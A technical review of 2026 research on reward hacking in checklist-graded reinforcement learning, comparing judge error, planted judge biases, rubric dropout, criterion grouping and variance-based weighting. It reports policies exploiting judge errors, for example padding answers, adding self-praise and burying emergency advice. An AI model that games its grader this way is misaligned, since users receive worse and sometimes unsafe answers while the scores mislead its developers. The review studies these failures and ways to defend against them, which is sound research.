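Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated judge error by changing only the training judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same checklists to the same answers. On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 82.9% of criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92.1%.

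Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had rejected at the previous checkpoint and now accepted. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three reference judges rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the training judge has newly accepted criterion $k$, and $J_k$ is 1 if the reference judges unanimously reject it.

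| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies exploited GPT-4o-mini just as much. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate on medical questions again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Some of that rise may come from judge noise. Each time the judge's verdict flips from no to yes by chance, it adds a "newly accepted" criterion, and these flips make up more of the total once real improvement slows. But the policy's HealthBench score also fell, from 29.3% at update 200 to 27.7% at update 450, after rising from 21.4% earlier in training. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 31.6%.

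The rates for gpt-oss-120b don't consist entirely of judge errors either. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, it matched the experts about as well as the three reference judges did, so the reference judges aren't necessarily right when they disagree with it.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36.0% of cases the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, in 34.6% it treated something implied as stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea in place of the specific one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge, gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. The researchers take the similar proportions as a sign of a general limit of checklist judging, but both judges come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses that other judges lack.

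The study also offers a warning signal that needs no reference judge. The policy writes ten answers with the checklist in its prompt, and the researchers measure how probable those answers are with and without the checklist:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token and $C$ is the checklist. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy is learning to write without the checklist what it would write with it. Within each run, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference judges' score, and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13 points of the reference score. Choosing the checkpoint by the training judge's score lost 0.45 to 1.81 points, so stopping early had a small benefit.

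### Biases planted in a judge

In an ordinary run, nobody knows in advance which errors the policy will exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment in which researchers plant the error themselves. One judge scores the response against the checklist, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise.

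They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the runs with the blessing bonus in the instruction task and the formatting bonus in the health task, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features there by chance. The table shows how the policy changed in the health runs.

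| Bonus during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 |
| None | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 44.4 |
| Blessings | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 |

With two of the biases, the policy still finished slightly above its starting score, so a developer who compared only the first and last scores would not have known that hacking had prevented most of the possible gain.

In the instruction task, hacking began at update 116 for particular words, 301 for formatting and 478 for self-praise. This order matches how often each feature accompanied good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues divided the odds of a feature appearing in good answers by its odds in other answers, and got 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53 respectively. If a feature tends to appear in good answers, the ordinary reward reinforces it before the policy has discovered the bonus. The health runs followed the same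 pattern, though six runs is a small sample.

Once hacking began, the feature the judge favoured usually spread quickly, but formatting did not. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time with the format and at least 95% of the time with the others. A bias is evidently harder to exploit when the policy struggles to produce the favoured feature.

Knowing when hacking began also lets researchers test detectors. The researchers built an agent that reads the prompts, responses and total scores from a training log, but not the separate bonus. It estimates the update at which hacking began and gives its evidence. They compare this estimate with the onset in CHERRL, the point at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature pass set thresholds. However, a planted feature is easier to recognise than the errors Mahmoud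 and colleagues found, so an agent that spots repeated blessings could still miss a judge that keeps accepting responses that meet only half of a two-part requirement.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to reduce the reward a policy can gain from a judge's errors. At each update, the training code randomly leaves out some of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and scores every response in the group on the rest. A stock phrase that satisfies the judge on one criterion then raises the reward only when that criterion is in use.

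Two measures of reward hacking are the gap between the two judges' scores and the overclaim fraction, which is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects. Suppose the training judge accepts eight of ten criteria, and the reference judge accepts five of those eight and one other. The gap is 20 percentage points (80% minus 60%), and the overclaim fraction is 30%, because the reference judge rejected three of the criteria that the training judge accepted. Criteria that only the reference judge accepts shrink the gap but don't change the overclaim fraction.

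GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the reference judge. Without dropout, the reference judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% near update 240 and then fell. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. The table gives averages over updates 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Reference score, no dropout | With 50% dropout | Overclaim, no dropout | With 50% dropout |
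|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2% | 30.1% | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 57.4% | 37.3% | 29.5% |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2% | 26.2% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 43.7% | 46.7% | 43.4% |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3% | 16.3% | 57.6% | 55.3% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 37.8% | 48.3% | 44.1% |

The medical gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice, and the second run reached 23.1%, no better than training without dropout. The two runs used identical settings but differed by 3.1 points, which is more than any medical gain in the table. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, although it also comes from a single run.

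Dropout works in an unusual way, because it makes the reward noisier on purpose. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a share $f$ of the criteria multiplies every response's expected advantage by the same factor, $1-f$. It also adds noise with a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the response's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. Take one response that leads its group by four points on a single criterion, and another that leads by one point on each of four. With 50% dropout, both lead by two points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Training should therefore move less steadily towards a trick that wins one criterion than towards a broad improvement. The researchers present this as an intuition that their experiments don't establish.

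Repeated criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria cover the same requirement, independent 50% dropout removes all three in only 12.5% of updates. A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together, which raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six settings. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which again had two runs with each method. In the earlier pair of runs, independent dropout scored higher, 26.2% to 25.1%.

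Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. From its peak to update 600, the large science policy lost 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 with it. The peaks were close, at 67.5% and 69.8%, and both were far above the later averages. A developer who could run a reference judge would have gained more by stopping near update 200 than by adding dropout and continuing to train.

### Giving part of the judging to a program

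Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, reduce the number of decisions a judge has to make. Their method, RLR3, is for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or the position of an object, a language model copies that value out of the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The model sees neither the correct value nor the image, so it can't use them to fill in what the response left out. A judge handles only the criteria that no program can check.

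Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B had a higher average score on 15 benchmarks when trained with RLR3 than with a reward for the final answer alone. The averages were 77.7% against 76.4% on one set of training data, 78.1% against 76.4% on a second, and 78.2% against 77.4% on a third. Separate audits found that program checks and hidden answers reduced wrongly accepted criteria. But RLR3 also changes how the verdicts are combined, so the benchmark gains don't isolate the effect of the checks. The researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on those same benchmarks, which would hide a decline late in training.

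A program could check the dose in an answer about a baby's fever, but not whether the advice to seek help was clear. Most criteria for such a question would still depend on the judge and be subject to its mistakes.

### What the checklist leaves out

Even with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained met more criteria while other qualities declined. Three reference judges compared its answers with the untrained policy's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklist, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. Of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, 304 showed this reversal.

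The judges without the checklist also rated five qualities from 1 to 7:

| | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible reason is that the checklists mainly reward what an answer includes. Criteria that ask for something to appear in the answer carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rate of safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

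Longer answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. When the policy met more of the inclusion criteria on a given prompt, the number of false claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), while the error rate hardly changed (−0.01). Much of the lost correctness may therefore come from making more claims, each of which could be wrong.

The judges who worked without the checklist were still instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A reader who wanted every possible cause of a symptom might agree with the checklist scores instead. The conflict was also milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and those about what to avoid carry 22.5% of the weight. It arose on 237 of 718 prompts, and the overall rating fell by 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the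 other set of questions. This is consistent with missing penalties causing the conflict, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

### Attacking the checklist before training

If the trouble lies in gaps, developers can look for them before the policy does. RubricArmor, the method of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, works in rounds:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should pass every criterion despite a serious fault.
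2. The judge checks that the response earns full marks, and another model checks that the fault is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the checklist so that the response loses marks.
4. A reviewer model checks that the revision catches the fault and keeps the other valid criteria.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change. In the fever example, the attacker might submit the complete answer that recommends aspirin, and the repair would add a criterion against unsafe drugs.

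The researchers tested the checklists on nine sets of paired responses. With the repaired lists, the better response scored higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for lists that a model wrote straight from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker described possible faults instead of writing a response, accuracy fell to 71.7%. On one benchmark, the repairs raised the average number of criteria only from 4.36 to 4.66, so they mostly sharpened existing criteria.

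Policies trained on the repaired lists came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the margins varied widely. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.3% with the repaired lists, 22.8% with the next-best lists and 18.2% with the unrepaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the lead over the next-best lists was only 0.3 points.

These results show better checklists and somewhat better policies, but they are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because Yang and colleagues didn't compare a training judge with a reference judge during training. The attacker is also a different model from the policy and gets at most seven attempts per prompt, so the policy may find gaps that the attacker missed. The reward is still simply the share of criteria met, so the answer with the aspirin would lose credit for one criterion and keep it for all the rest.

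### Easy points for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines compensation by keeping the criteria fixed and changing how they are combined. Before training the policy, the researchers edited 300 of its medical answers and recorded how the weighted sum changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without explaining it raised the sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it.

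The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B for 300 updates with several versions of the reward, using three random seeds for each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the results for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of points earned on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, judged by a separate set of physicians' criteria.

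| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, maximum response length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold jointly | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

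Shorter answers and heavier weights barely helped. A strong KL penalty raised appropriateness to 49.3, but mainly because the policy hardly changed. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, gave lower scores throughout but also ranked the weighted sum last. It scored appropriateness at 33.7 for the untrained policy, 14.4 for the weighted sum, 22.4 for the grouped criteria and 20.3 for ProRubric.

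For the test prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum gave a 10,890-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer not bury the emergency referral in text. The ProRubric policy's answer was 5,277 characters long and met both criteria.

### Criteria that must hold together

The paper proposes its own remedy, ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist's items into two to five groups and rewrites each group as one description with a failure clause. The judge gives one verdict per group, and an answer earns the group's combined weight only if it meets everything in the description and the failure clause doesn't apply.

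One prompt came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups covering emergency care, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent fails the emergency group, whatever else it contains.

Grouping changes what each criterion is worth. If a group has weight $W$ and the answer meets each criterion $j$ independently with probability $p_j$, then a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward in proportion to

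$$W \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

Compared with a weighted sum, ProRubric gives less reward for meeting a criterion when the policy often misses the others in its group, and more when it usually meets them. In a group of four equal criteria with total weight $W$, meeting one criterion always adds $W/4$ to a weighted sum. Under ProRubric, it adds an average of $W/8$ if the policy meets each of the other three half the time, and $0.73W$ if it meets each of them 90% of the time.

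However, the reward still adds the groups' scores together. In the car-accident checklist, the emergency group carries 59 of 233 points, so an answer that fails it can still earn 75% of the reward. Putting all the criteria in one group closes that loophole, but it gave every answer the same reward in about two-thirds of rollout groups, so the policy learned nothing from them. The single-group version matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage.

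ProRubric also remained 17 points below the untrained policy on appropriateness. When judges compared whole answers without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's in 67% of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained policy's in 80%. A simpler method, fine-tuning the same model on good example answers without reinforcement learning, did better on medical questions. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, it lost 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, where ProRubric gained 2.8.

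RLR3 is stricter about compensation between criteria. It labels each criterion essential or additional, and sets the whole reward to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If emergency advice is labelled essential, no number of minor points can make up for omitting it. The rule depends on labelling the right criteria as essential, and if every response in a group fails one, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

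The rule can also punish good responses. Yu and colleagues first widen the differences between a group's scores on each criterion. If all the scores on a criterion are high, only the best response keeps full credit, and the others count as partly meeting it. A response that comes a close second on two essential criteria can therefore earn nothing. The benchmark results don't show how much the ordered rule helps or how often it punishes good responses this way.

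### The list or the sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in their medical policy to criteria that the checklists lacked. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal but attributes it mainly to the weighted sum. Its best evidence is the policy trained on grouped criteria with their original wording, which recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum lost. The policy trained on one overall score recovered more, but it is weaker evidence because a judge giving such a score can also mark an answer down for faults that the list omits.

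Another result in the same paper supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Under the ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. With the same criterion added, ProRubric reached 43.1. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because it nearly duplicates what the physicians' criteria measure. That is reasonable, but the gain under the weighted sum still suggests that the checklists were missing something important.

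ProRubric doesn't separate the two explanations, since its failure clauses introduce penalties that the original checklists may lack. Removing most of these clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds. Judge error probably also contributed. A judge from the same family as the training judge accepted physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected in 27.5% of cases before training. This rate rose to between 44% and 46% after training on the weighted sum.

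The effect of the weighted sum also differs by subject. On a shared test of appropriateness, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science but raised them by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. Grouping the original science criteria recovered only 2.6 points in the one seed tested, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered an average of 7.5. In science, then, the wording of the criteria seems to matter more than the grouping alone.

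A direct test would try the two changes separately and together. Researchers would take one set of checklists and a copy that keeps the original wording but adds penalties for false and irrelevant material, then train policies on each with a weighted sum and with groups. They would need the same accurate judge throughout, several seeds, and physicians to compare the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. Grouping the original criteria should restore most of the lost quality if the weighted sum is the main cause, while the added penalties should restore it even under a sum if the main cause is gaps in the checklists. The existing medical runs cover part of this design, scoring 26.0 with the original sum, 34.2 with the sum and one more criterion, and 34.9 with the original criteria in groups. No run combines the added criterion with the original wording in groups, and none adds penalties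 aimed at false claims.

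## Weighting criteria by how well they separate answers

A fixed weight reflects how much a criterion matters in a finished answer, but not how much the policy can currently learn from it. For example, if eight responses to the parent who writes "My baby has a fever" all mention fluids, or all omit them, that criterion cancels out of the advantages and the policy learns nothing from it.

Criteria that give every response the same verdict are common. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52% and 81% of criteria did so within a group of responses, depending on the policy and the set of prompts. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, found that for two models before training, 17–26% of the criteria were passed by every response and another 20–33% were passed by none. About half of the criteria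 with the highest human weights also got unanimous verdicts, so the weights did not show which criteria separated responses.

When every response in a group gets the same score on a criterion, including that criterion in a plain average shrinks the differences between the responses' rewards. If this happens with one of three criteria, the rewards can differ by at most 0.67 instead of 1. Ordinary GRPO cancels this effect by dividing by the group's standard deviation, so deleting the criterion would leave every advantage unchanged. The shrinkage matters if the training code skips that division, adds the checklist score to another reward, or averages the criteria within categories first. Otherwise, reweighting affects training only by changing the relative weights of the criteria on which the responses differ.

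### Discriminative variance

The discriminative variance of a criterion measures how much its verdicts differ across the group. If $v_{ik}$ is 1 when response $i$ passes criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_k$ is the share of the $G$ responses that pass, then

$$V_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(v_{ik}-p_k)^2 = p_k(1-p_k)$$

In a group of eight responses, the variance of a criterion's pass/fail scores is 0 when all the responses pass or all fail, 0.109 when only one passes or only one fails, and 0.25 when the group splits evenly.

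Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, use this quantity as the weight. Their method is called DIVA, short for discriminative variance weighting. For yes-or-no verdicts, the reward is

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_k (V_k+\epsilon)\,v_{ik}}{\sum_k (V_k+\epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose all eight responses to the parent mention fluids, four also mention light clothing, and one says that a baby under three months needs urgent medical care. The variances are 0, 0.25 and 0.109, so light clothing gets 70% of the weight and urgent care 30%.

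| Responses | Criteria met | Plain average | DIVA reward | Advantage, plain | Advantage, DIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | fluids, clothing | 0.67 | 0.70 | +0.72 | +0.90 |
| One | fluids, urgent care | 0.67 | 0.30 | +0.72 | −0.24 |
| Three | fluids | 0.33 | 0 | −1.21 | −1.12 |

DIVA breaks the tie between the first two rows in favour of the clothing, so training would now make the one answer with the urgent advice less likely. If four responses had given that advice and one had mentioned clothing, DIVA would have favoured the advice instead. The formula doesn't account for which criterion matters more.

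The effect is strong because an evenly split criterion already has more influence under a plain average. If the verdicts on different criteria are independent, each criterion contributes to the variance of the reward in proportion to its squared weight times $V_k$. Clothing therefore contributes 2.3 times as much as urgent care with equal weights, and 12 times as much with DIVA's weights, which make the contribution proportional to $V_k^3$.

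Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Qwen3-8B, and better results than holistic reward models and earlier checklist methods. The comparison with earlier checklist methods is more relevant here, because the comparison with holistic reward models combines the benefit of using a checklist with the benefit of weighting it.

The model also uses the checklist after training. It evaluates its own answer criterion by criterion, puts the results in its context and revises the answer, and it can repeat these steps. This worked better than asking the model to criticise and correct itself in free form. The loop doesn't use variance across a group, so its success is evidence for checklists but not for DIVA's weights.

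### Adjusting human weights within limits

The method of Tyagi and colleagues, POW3R, keeps the human weight $w_k$ and multiplies it by a factor $\alpha_k$ that starts at 1. After each pass through the training prompts, it calculates a target for the factor:

$$\hat\alpha_k = \text{clip}\!\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g},\; 0.67,\; 1.5\right), \qquad g_k=\sqrt{V_k+\epsilon}$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ over the criteria in the same category, weighted by the human weights, and "clip" keeps the result between the two limits. The factor then moves a fifth of the way towards its target. Each category, such as completeness or truthfulness, keeps an equal share of the total reward.

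The limits keep the relative weight of two criteria in a category from changing by more than a factor of 2.24. Suppose the three criteria in the fever example are in one category, with urgent care worth 10 points and the other two worth 5 each. If the verdicts stayed the same from pass to pass, the weights would settle near 3.4 for fluids, 6.8 for clothing and 10.6 for urgent care. The answer that advises urgent care would earn 0.67 and those that mention clothing would earn 0.49, so the rewards would still reflect the human priorities.

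Tyagi and colleagues trained six policies, three on questions about images and three on HealthBench, and averaged three runs for each score. GPT-5.4-nano supplied the training verdicts and GPT-5.4-mini graded the results. These are the HealthBench scores:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.0 | 27.8 | 24.3 |
| Weighted sum | 29.6 | 29.9 | 25.4 |
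| Equal share for each category | 30.5 | 30.7 | 27.1 |
| POW3R | 32.7 | 31.5 | 28.1 |

POW3R had the highest checklist score for all six policies. It led the weighted sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Giving the categories equal shares accounted for a good part of that lead, and the reweighting itself added 0.8 to 2.2 points. The reweighting did less to raise the share of responses that met every required criterion. On HealthBench, POW3R led on that measure for Qwen3-4B and trailed by 0.1 to 0.2 points for the other two policies, a difference of about one answer in the 500-question test.

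The paper also reports that POW3R needs 2.5 to 4 times fewer updates to reach the same score, which is harder to accept. In its example run, an image policy trained with POW3R reached a validation score of 46% by update 83, while one trained with the category-balanced reward took until update 332. But POW3R's factors all equal 1 during the first pass through the training prompts, so the two rewards are identical until that pass ends. With the batch settings that Tyagi and colleagues give, an update covers at most 32 prompts, so a pass through their 8,000 prompts would take at least 250 updates. Unless the actual batches were larger, the early lead must have come from something other than the factors, such as variation between runs. The factors also differed little within a category, with a standard deviation that averaged only 0.06 to 0.09 over the whole run.

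### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

DIVA and POW3R both add up weighted verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with an estimate of quality, using item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams. In their Rubric Response Theory (RRT), a response with quality $z$ passes criterion $k$ with probability

$$P_k(z) = \Phi\big(a_k(z-b_k)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_k$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination $a_k$ determines how sharply that chance changes with quality. With a discrimination of 2, a response one unit above the difficulty passes 98% of the time and a response one unit below passes 2% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.2, the figures are 58% and 42%, so a pass reveals very little.

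The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all of a response's verdicts together:

$$R_i = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_k \log \Pr(v_{ik}\mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2}\right]$$

The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, the assumed average quality. Suppose a checklist has two criteria, both with a discrimination of 1, but with difficulties of 0 and 2. A response that passes only the easier criterion gets a reward of about 0.4, and a response that passes only the harder one gets about 0.6. A plain average would give both 0.5.

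Eight verdicts are too few to estimate a criterion's difficulty and discrimination well. Yazdani and colleagues compared separate sets of eight responses to the same prompts. After excluding criteria that were nearly always passed or failed, they found that the majority verdict differed between sets for 26% to 32% of the rest. They therefore train a small network to predict both parameters from the text of the prompt and criterion, and keep updating it as the policy changes.

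The experiments compared the methods on four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts, with Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the judge. The score is the average share of checklist points earned.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 70.0 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| Plain GRPO, weighted sum | 73.8 |
| RRT, with difficulty taken from pass rates | 73.8–73.9 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
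| RRT, with the network | 75.5 |

Each method had only one training run, and the confidence intervals reflect the choice of prompts, not variation between runs. The differences of about a point could therefore be chance variation between runs. The scoring also puts DIVA at a disadvantage, because it counts human-assigned points that DIVA's formula ignores. The researchers also applied DIVA to yes-or-no verdicts, while Cook and colleagues' original uses graded scores. On the main science prompts, DIVA finished half a point ahead of plain GRPO.

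RRT's lead did not extend to other policies. Qwen3.5-2B met 59.2% of criteria with RRT and 59.4% with plain GRPO, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met 53.8% and 53.7%. But RRT reached these scores with shorter answers. The typical Qwen3.5-2B response grew by 22% with RRT and by 134% with plain GRPO. This difference matters because checklists with few penalties encouraged the long medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

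The model can also reduce the amount of judging by indicating which unjudged criterion would reveal most about the group's responses, so the training code can skip the rest. With half the criteria judged, RRT scored 73.9, about the same as plain GRPO with all of them. On the medical and science prompts, this halved the judging time and shortened each update by 24% to 29%.

However, RRT's single quality scale relies on the strong assumption that better responses are more likely to pass every criterion. If a checklist rewards both brevity and complete coverage, a response may have to give up one for the other, and no single value of $z$ describes that response well.

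### When the judge flips a coin

A high discriminative variance doesn't prove that a criterion separates good responses from bad. Suppose one criterion truly distinguishes two of the eight responses, and the judge gets all eight verdicts right. Its variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.19. On a second criterion the judge guesses, with an even chance of yes or no each time. The expected variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \frac{1}{4}\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right) = 0.22$$

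so DIVA gives the guesses more weight, on average, than the correct verdicts. The coin-flip criterion gets the larger weight in 71% of groups, an equal weight in 22% and a smaller one in only 7%.

This follows from the formula alone, and it gets worse as training succeeds. Once seven of the eight responses pass the real criterion, its variance is 0.109, while the variance of the coin-flip criterion still averages 0.22. Criteria the judge can't assess therefore keep their weight while those the policy masters lose it. POW3R's limits contain the damage, but its gradual updates don't remove it, because the coin-flip criterion has a high variance on average, not just in an unlucky group. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias in the verdicts would also steer the weights.

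Exam theory uses the opposite rule. *Psychometric Tests* (2026) derives the weights that estimate a person's ability most precisely, and they are inversely proportional to each item's error variance. Discriminative variance includes both real differences and error, so either one raises a criterion's weight. Chen and colleagues' screening test separates the two and would give the coin-flip criterion a signal-to-noise ratio of zero.

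Yazdani and colleagues come close to measuring the problem. They flipped some of the verdicts on 30% of the criteria and compared the resulting advantages with those from a plain average of the original verdicts. A similarity of 100% means the update's direction is unchanged. The table gives the results at the lowest of three levels of corruption.

| Prompts | Plain average | Sum with human weights | POW3R | DIVA | RRT |
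|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 68.9% | 66.6% | 64.1% | 60.4% | 72.1% |
| Science | 62.2% | 60.3% | 57.8% | 52.9% | 66.5% |
| Science, second set | 51.5% | 43.9% | 41.6% | 39.7% | 54.3% |
| General | 61.0% | 61.0% | 58.2% | 51.6% | 63.0% |

DIVA's advantages drifted the most in every row, 8.5 to 11.8 points more than the plain average's. POW3R's drifted 2.3 to 2.8 points more than those of the human-weighted sum it starts from. The benchmark favours the plain average, since the other methods would differ from it even with perfect verdicts. But this can explain only part of DIVA's extra drift, because its advantages were 94% to 97% similar to the plain average's before the verdicts were corrupted.

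RRT did best because it can learn to lower the discrimination of a criterion whose verdicts disagree with the others. In this test, the researchers fitted RRT's parameters to 48 responses per prompt instead of using the network. The benefit also depends on noise being concentrated in some criteria. RRT was 0.8 points less faithful than the plain average when they spread random errors over all the criteria at a higher level of corruption, and 1.2 points less faithful when the judge was lenient towards long responses.

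The experiment uses artificial noise and measures the direction of updates, not the quality of trained policies. GPT-5.5 was far more consistent than a coin flip. On criteria with mixed results, two of its readings of the same response disagreed 10% to 14% of the time. Noise is a greater danger with the small judges that many training experiments use, and with vague criteria such as whether an answer is engaging.

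### Weights that change during training

DIVA recalculates its weights for every group, so the same response can earn very different rewards in different groups. Suppose seven of the eight fever answers mention clothing and one gives the urgent advice. The two criteria have equal variances, so the average reward is 0.50. If the eighth answer then mentions clothing as well, that criterion loses its weight, and the average reward falls to 0.13 although the answers have improved. With the plain average, the reward would have risen from 0.67 to 0.71.

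GRPO still works when the weights change, because it compares responses only within a group that shares the same weights. But the training log becomes less useful, because the reward can rise or fall when only the weights have changed. Developers who use changing weights therefore need to record a score with fixed weights as well. Tyagi and colleagues do this by evaluating every policy with the original human weights.

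Shifting weights could also make training less steady. Eight verdicts give only a rough estimate of a pass rate, so DIVA's weights fluctuate even if the policy doesn't change. POW3R dampens this by moving each factor only part of the way toward its new value. Errors on a single criterion are too sparse to guide its weight, so *MetaRubric* (2026) pools criteria that play the same role in different prompts and adjusts their weights together after each training stage. It is unknown whether any of these methods affects how often training collapses or oscillates.

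### Rare but vital criteria

Safety requirements tend to have low variance. A competent policy seldom recommends aspirin for a baby, so most groups contain no violation, and a group with a single violation has a variance of only 0.109. A criterion on tone that splits the group evenly gets more than twice that weight. *DVAO* (2026) applies a similar principle to whole rewards, multiplying each reward's fixed weight by that reward's standard deviation within the group. A separate safety reward would lose influence whenever the responses were almost equally safe.

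Weighting by failure instead of variance treats the rare success differently. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains general-purpose agents, sets each criterion's weight in proportion to

$$\lambda + (1-p_k)$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. In the original fever group, with $\lambda$ at zero, urgent care gets a weight of 0.875 and clothing 0.5. The answer with the urgent advice earns 0.64 and those that mention clothing earn 0.36, which reverses DIVA's ranking. Near update 110, the policy scored about 0.75 with this weighting and 0.70 without it. *Focal Reward* (2026) also moves weight towards the criteria with the most room for improvement.

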